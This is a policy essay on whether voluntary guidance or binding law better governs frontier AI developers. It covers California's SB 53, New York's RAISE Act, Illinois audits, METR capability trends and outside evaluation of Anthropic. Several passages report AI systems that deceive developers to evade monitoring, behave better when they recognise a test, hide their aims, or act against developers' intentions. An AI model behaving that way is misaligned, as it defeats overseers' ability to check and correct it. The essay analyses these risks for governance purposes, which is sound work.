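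New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction, but reaching agreement with the governor took much longer. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025, six months after it passed, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The governor had complained that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

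These cases suggest that how quickly a text is adopted depends at least as much on what it demands and how many people can block it as on whether it is binding. A law that mostly requires companies to publish documents they already write can pass in months, while guidance that needs detailed technical agreement can take years.

### Delay measured against AI progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task, usually in software, would take a skilled person, and then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds for t months, task length grows by a factor of

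2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Comparable case | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Drafting the EU Code of Practice | 2.8 | about 7 times |
| 20 months | The leveraged lending letter's effect on banks | 5.6 | about 47 times |
| 36 months | Slightly less than the AI Act took to become law | 10 | about 1,000 times |

Suppose officials start writing when the best model can complete one-hour tasks. After 10 months, models could complete tasks that take a person most of a working day. After 36 months, they could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

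The longest projection is the least reliable, because small errors compound. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a 10 per cent error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put growth over 36 months between about 550 and 2,200 times.

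Whether the pace lasts matters more. METR estimated a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and at that rate 36 months brings growth of only about 35 times. EU legislators drafted the AI Act while AI was advancing at roughly that slower pace, so the table describes a law that someone starts drafting now.

The same multiple of task length can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

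Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, which is messier. Naam finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on research inside the company, and that the gap is growing. If Naam is right, officials have more time than the table suggests.

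A model that can complete tasks seven times as long is not therefore seven times as dangerous, because the danger depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Models might become far better at programming without giving anyone more help with a weapon, or they might acquire a dangerous ability in a single release. The calculation estimates how much the technology may change while a text is being drafted, but not how much harm the delay will cause.

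Legislation is also slow to revise. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Assembly committee expected that more efficient training might let developers build a dangerous model with fewer. An earlier draft let California's attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation. In the final version, a state department advises the legislature once a year, starting by January 2027, and legislators must pass a new bill to change the law.

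If a weakness in the threshold became obvious just after one of these reviews, the state might wait 12 months for the next review and another nine for a bill. By then, task length would have grown about 57-fold at the pace METR reports. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so the regulator may be able to update some requirements sooner.

### From company policies to state law

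SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which companies had already promised to do in Seoul. The law came two years after Anthropic published one of the first such frameworks.

The text of California's act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislators concluded that the public needed mandatory reporting because some companies reported too little or too inconsistently.

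The act's main duties apply to a developer that has trained or begun training a model above the computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover outside assessments, the security of model weights, and the developer's own use of its models.

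Under the act, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose partly because Google's promises had no such deadline. However, the act does not count a release made mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company that calls a public release experimental might rely on that exception, but it would have to show that testing was the main purpose.

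The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. SB 53 has no such rule. It only requires developers to explain how they manage risk, whereas its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer whose framework includes a promise to stop must keep that promise, but it can remove the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

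Other states followed California's model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the RAISE Act aligns directly with SB 53 rather than adding conflicting rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international approaches, including the Seoul commitments, and finds the same four elements in them: a safety framework, publication, risk assessment and risk reduction.

The main addition in Illinois, the third state, is a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table takes the Illinois terms from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, and the New York deadline and penalties from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating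 Frontier AI Models*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
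| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold, and a smaller share for any larger one. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 15 times as much. Breaking a framework is now illegal in California, but a developer that would lose a large market by following its framework may still find the fine worth paying.

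The reporting deadlines also apply to fewer incidents than they seem to. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the act defines most incidents by the harm they cause. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

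SB 53 gives guidance another way to become legally binding. California may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least roughly as strict as its own. If a developer declares that it will follow that document instead of the state's requirements, failing to meet the guidance violates California law.

### Whether guidance prepares law or postpones it

Supporters of guidance argue that it lets companies and officials test a practice before a legislature makes it compulsory. SB 53 fits this description well, because safety frameworks had existed for two years by 2025 and legislators could copy a practice that the largest developers had already shown could work.

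A company's promises can also weaken its case against regulation. In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed the EU code, the RAISE Act's two sponsors argued that the signatures showed the most advanced developers could follow such rules after all (New York State Senate, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025).

Some developers came to support the laws. Anthropic backed SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). A company that already does what a law requires loses little by supporting it and gains if its rivals must do the same. Trade groups still objected to the Illinois bill, citing liability and the effect on open-source developers.

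Critics argue that guidance gives politicians an excuse to wait. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he cited guidance on national security risks, which the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, was developing, as an example of expert work that could inform later policy. The law he signed a year later left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without the guidance, because he also objected that the bill singled out the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. The White House promises were a stopgap until federal regulation, and more than three years later Congress had still not passed any. But Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so the promises may have had little to do with the delay.

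Each view seems right about a different kind of rule. Company frameworks made it easier to pass a law requiring frameworks, while unfinished guidance helped justify delaying a rule that could stop a release. The Illinois audit is the best evidence that laws can require more than companies have already agreed to, because none of the earlier promises included a compulsory yearly audit.

### How quickly each can disappear

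An agency can withdraw guidance in a day. The OCC and the FDIC did this with the leveraged lending guidance, which had been in place for more than 12 years. A president can cancel an executive order just as fast, even one that binds companies. President Biden's order of October 2023 led to a requirement that developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2025, California adopted the same threshold by statute, which a president cannot revoke.

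Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Trump issued an order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard". Eight days later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. A federal statute would be a greater threat to state laws than the order, since SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

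Laws are easiest to weaken after they are signed but before they take effect. The EU postponed its high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to apply, New York narrowed the RAISE Act nine months before it was to take effect, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before the original applied. Wilson Sonsini notes that in Illinois, the duties on frameworks and audits begin after most of the law has taken effect. The audits start in January 2028, which gives opponents almost 18 months from the governor's signature to persuade legislators to delay or drop them.

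## Whether guidance suits frontier AI risks

The experience of banks and listed companies suggests five conditions under which guidance is more likely to work.

| Condition | Where it seems to have helped | Where it was missing or not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor sees inside the firm | Closely supervised banks cut leveraged lending most | Construction firms that rarely see an inspector ignore safety guidance |
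| Expectations are specific enough to check | Banks could calculate whether they exceeded the property lending thresholds | Banks did not react to the first leveraged lending letter, whose scope was unclear |
| A legal backstop exists | UK companies changed their boards after the Cadbury committee warned of legislation | Too few Norwegian companies met the target for women directors until it became a quota |
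| The guidance covers every firm that can create the risk | UK listing rules applied to every listed company | Leveraged lending moved to nonbanks |
| Harm shows early enough to correct | Morrison appointed outside directors after its profit warnings | Many property-heavy banks failed once the market crashed |

No study has isolated the effect of any one condition, and these cases differ in many other ways. Still, if frontier AI meets few of the conditions, the success of guidance in banking and company governance is weak evidence that it will work with AI developers.

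### Who can see inside a developer

The government institutes that test AI models have depended on developers' consent, whereas bank examiners can read a bank's files and question its staff without permission. In August 2024 the US institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to keep working through voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body rather than a regulator, also tests what companies agree to share.

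This access can be useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the UK team had received versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and that the US team had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But the institutes mainly test models and safeguards, whereas bank examiners also look at how a bank makes decisions. Companies can also choose when to give access. Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

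In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for other companies.

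Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The lack of authority is the more serious objection, because hiring more staff with fewer ties to the industry would not fix it.

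METR has since published reviews of Anthropic under two sets of terms.

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The risk that models act against their developer's intentions | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the risks of that |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
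| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about research speed |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

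That reason for reassurance will not last. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, developers need a new safety argument for each more capable model, and METR's own measurements show capabilities growing quickly. A bank's capital, by contrast, protects it against losses whether or not its managers are competent or honest.

In the November assessment, deeper access let METR learn more, but redactions meant the public could check less of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the redactions as protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. Bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, but they can order a bank to fix a problem. An evaluator without that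 power depends much more on what it may publish.

### What an outsider could check

Anyone could work out from a bank's quarterly report whether its property loans exceeded 300 per cent of its capital. But AI safety frameworks usually set thresholds based on what a model can do, and evaluators have to estimate that from tests.

Those tests can fail to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

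Companies can also reach a reassuring conclusion from thin evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic again judged the risk low in its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that it was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank and its examiner could not disagree in this way about whether the bank had crossed the 300 per cent line.

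Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Rost argues that disclosure is then no longer an adequate remedy, because an overseer who receives every document still cannot tell whether the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Rost adds that in some arrangements the AI system becomes part of the process that governs it. In one section of Anthropic's report, for example, Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. Rost's six cases cannot show whether capable AI causes weak oversight, since the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions.

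Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing safety. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to pass it. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

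Some expectations are easy to check. An outsider can tell whether a developer published a safety report by the release date, and an embedded evaluator could confirm that the developer waited 14 days before using a new model for research. But these expectations concern procedure, and following them may change little, as happened when UK companies split the roles of chair and chief executive.

### Whether developers should expect binding law

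The EU and California can now penalise frontier developers, but the threat from the US federal government is much less clear.

On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

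That could have been a warning like the Cadbury committee's, but at the same event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that believed the vice president would see little legal risk in doing the minimum.

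The accord may still matter if states or courts use it later, or if another serious incident changes the politics. For now, developers have better reason to fear penalties from the EU and California than from the US federal government. The EU and California both mostly punish failures to assess, report and follow a plan.

### Open-weight models and coverage

The leveraged lending guidance pushed business towards nonbanks that it did not cover. Something similar could happen in AI if safety promises make the signers' models more expensive or restrictive, and customers turn to developers that made no such promises.

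The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify. They said companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples, according to The Record, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

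The report shows that a large supply of AI is not covered by most of the voluntary commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for instance, did not sign the ones made in Seoul. But the report is poor evidence that the commitments caused customers to leave. Leveraged lending moved soon after regulators clarified their guidance, whereas the chairmen's reasons for using Chinese models would apply even if no American company had made a safety promise.

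The risk also spreads differently. A leveraged loan that a bank turned down could move to one fund, but a model's weights can be copied without limit, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can also strip out the safeguards. One careless release could therefore undermine the guidance more than a large shift in market share would. But most of the business that the chairmen describe is not dangerous. For example, DoorDash would not make weapons easier to build by using a Chinese model to answer customers.

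Regulators also had more indirect influence over nonbank lenders, because many of them borrowed from banks and examiners could ask the banks about those loans. The US government has no comparable influence over a Chinese developer, though it can restrict the sale of advanced chips and influence the developer's American customers. The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Excluding Chinese models might protect the government's own systems, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

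The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, so guidance that covers only the leaders can give governments and companies time to prepare. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model with good safeguards, they have those months before the ability becomes freely available. They might use them to patch software or improve screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The benefit is temporary, and it shrinks if the gap between the models narrows.

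Risk can also move within a company, as it may have done in banks after the 2006 property guidance. A developer that holds back a public release may keep using the model for its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on such internal use. California's law does require frameworks to address internal use.

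### Warnings, and the weakest firm

Many industries became safer by learning from disasters. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Officials can likewise improve weak guidance after it fails, as long as the first failures are small enough to survive.

Some AI failures have given useful warnings. After the 2026 incidents in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra notes. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but its victims could recover and OpenAI could study what went wrong.

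There may be no such warning before a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, or before a model that has hidden its aims acts on them. A period without incidents says little about rare disasters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", with confidence that came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. Taken alone, that is weak evidence. If a model had a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each week, it would still get through ten weeks without one about 5 per cent of the time:

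0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten weeks without an incident after a model's release rule out only very high risks, and an unreleased model has no such record.

How much compliance is enough also depends on whether a failure could be catastrophic. Suppose an ordinary problem, such as weak data security, costs the customers of each of ten firms $10 million a year. If each firm has a 95 per cent chance of following guidance that fixes the problem, the expected annual loss falls from $100 million to $5 million. If one firm doesn't follow the guidance, its own customers still lose money, but customers of the firms that do are protected.

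Now suppose that the ten firms promise not to release a model that could cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the promise, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten keep it is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one firm breaks the promise. Each firm would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable to give a 95 per cent chance that all ten keep it.

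Real developers do not decide independently. A shared standard or a common regulator could lead all of them to keep a promise, while a race could lead all of them to break it. If their decisions matched perfectly, there would be a 95 per cent chance that all ten kept the promise and a 5 per cent chance that none did. Four leading developers recently weakened their pledges to pause, which suggests that such decisions are at least partly linked.

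A broken promise is not yet a catastrophe, either. The next table adds an invented chance that any one breach leads to disaster.

| Chance that a breach causes a catastrophe | Risk if all ten firms break the promise | Risk if each has a 95% chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 22% |

In the top row, the promise reduces the risk by about 95 per cent, as it did for data security. Average compliance is therefore a reasonable guide when firms are alike and most breaches do no harm. Even so, a 0.5 per cent chance of an event that kills a million people means 5,000 expected deaths, which few governments would accept from a voluntary scheme.

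Average compliance is most misleading when the firm that refuses is also the most dangerous. Suppose that, without the promise, nine careful firms would each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth, careless firm would have a 10 per cent chance. The total risk is about 10.8 per cent. If only the nine careful firms keep the promise, and doing so eliminates their risk, compliance is 90 per cent but the total risk falls only to 10 per cent.

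Voluntary promises are prone to this problem because they require the least change from careful firms, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

### Guidance first

Supporters of guidance have a strong point about uncertainty. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez favour guidance because any organisation can start or amend it and it can cross borders. *Soft law 2.0* adds that guidance can prepare the way for regulation, supplement it or replace it.

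Wildeford explains how regulating too early can go wrong. American environmental reviews, which Congress introduced to protect nature, can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. A law requiring today's safety tests might similarly make developers keep using methods that no longer work.

*Soft law 2.0* supports non-binding guidance but proposes building incentives into each programme so that compliance does not depend on goodwill alone. For instance, developers might have to comply to get insurance or research grants. The paper also cites video game publishers, who created their own rating system to avoid government regulation. Insurance seems promising for ordinary accidents, since an insurer that has to pay for them will want to inspect the developer. It would help less with a catastrophe that cost more than the insurer could pay.

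The best reply to this position is that developers have used the flexibility for their own convenience. They can update a promise when they learn more, but also when it is about to become a burden. The video game publishers acted because they feared legislation, and the White House has given AI companies less reason to fear it.

### Principles that harden into rules

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose that governments first require frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, while regulators closely oversee how they do so. The requirements would become more specific as everybody learned which practices worked. Unlike guidance, the principles would be binding from the start.

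The proposal fits the uneven state of the science. Detailed rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, which critics of the UK code also complain about. Broad principles leave room for better methods, which Schuett and colleagues think developers are currently best placed to invent.

A broad duty to keep systems "safe and secure" is hard to enforce, because the official who decides whether a developer has met it must understand the technology about as well as the developer does and have access to the evidence. Schuett and colleagues call for governments to build that expertise urgently. Until they do, a developer could satisfy the duty with a long document that nobody in government can challenge. If the details arrive late, the duties themselves can also be delayed, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules.

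### Binding duties for the leading developers

Amodei proposed a more demanding programme in November 2026. Federal law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, perhaps by making a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

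Such a law would address two of the problems above. Evaluators with a legal right of access could stay when a company no longer wanted them, which would meet Gyges's main objection. And if every leading American developer had to wait, none would fall behind another by being careful. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

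Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness but objects to letting the industry decide how to restrain itself. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's argument is mostly about who should write the rules, so a legislature could accept much of Amodei's programme and still follow Karpf's advice.

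Anthropic's lobbying gives this worry some support. The company circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin thought it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz saw some good provisions in the bill but doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the company's wider record, including its support for California's law and its costly safeguards against biological weapons.

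### A ban or a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

The calculation with ten firms helps explain the appeal of a ban. If one failure could be irreversible and nobody can make every firm 99.5 per cent reliable, it may be safer to prohibit the activity for all of them. A ban would also spare officials some difficult judgements about whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

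Legislators would still have to define what to ban. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise AI that people already use. If the definition were narrow, developers could stay just outside it. A ban in one country would also not stop developers elsewhere, who could take over the work as nonbanks took over leveraged lending. Supporters can answer that an American ban would make an international agreement easier to negotiate, though China might not accept one.

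Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would forbid recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is closer to Amodei's proposal than the original bill was, though Amodei would slow this activity rather than forbid it. Either rule would need inspectors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot easily see how much of a developer's research its models are doing.

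### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors.

The concern is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. A mandatory wait between models could also protect whoever was ahead when the law took effect. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Their response fits this concern, but it also fits a sincere fear of a race that no company can leave on its own.

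Lawmakers can design the law to reduce the danger. California, New York and Illinois exempt smaller companies from their main duties, and a government could pay for evaluators with a levy that rises with revenue. The waiting period would most often bind the developer with the strongest model, so a trailing rival might gain from it.

Sacks's charge also applies to voluntary guidance, perhaps more strongly. A company that wanted to shape the rules for its own benefit would have less need to lobby Congress if it could keep writing them itself.
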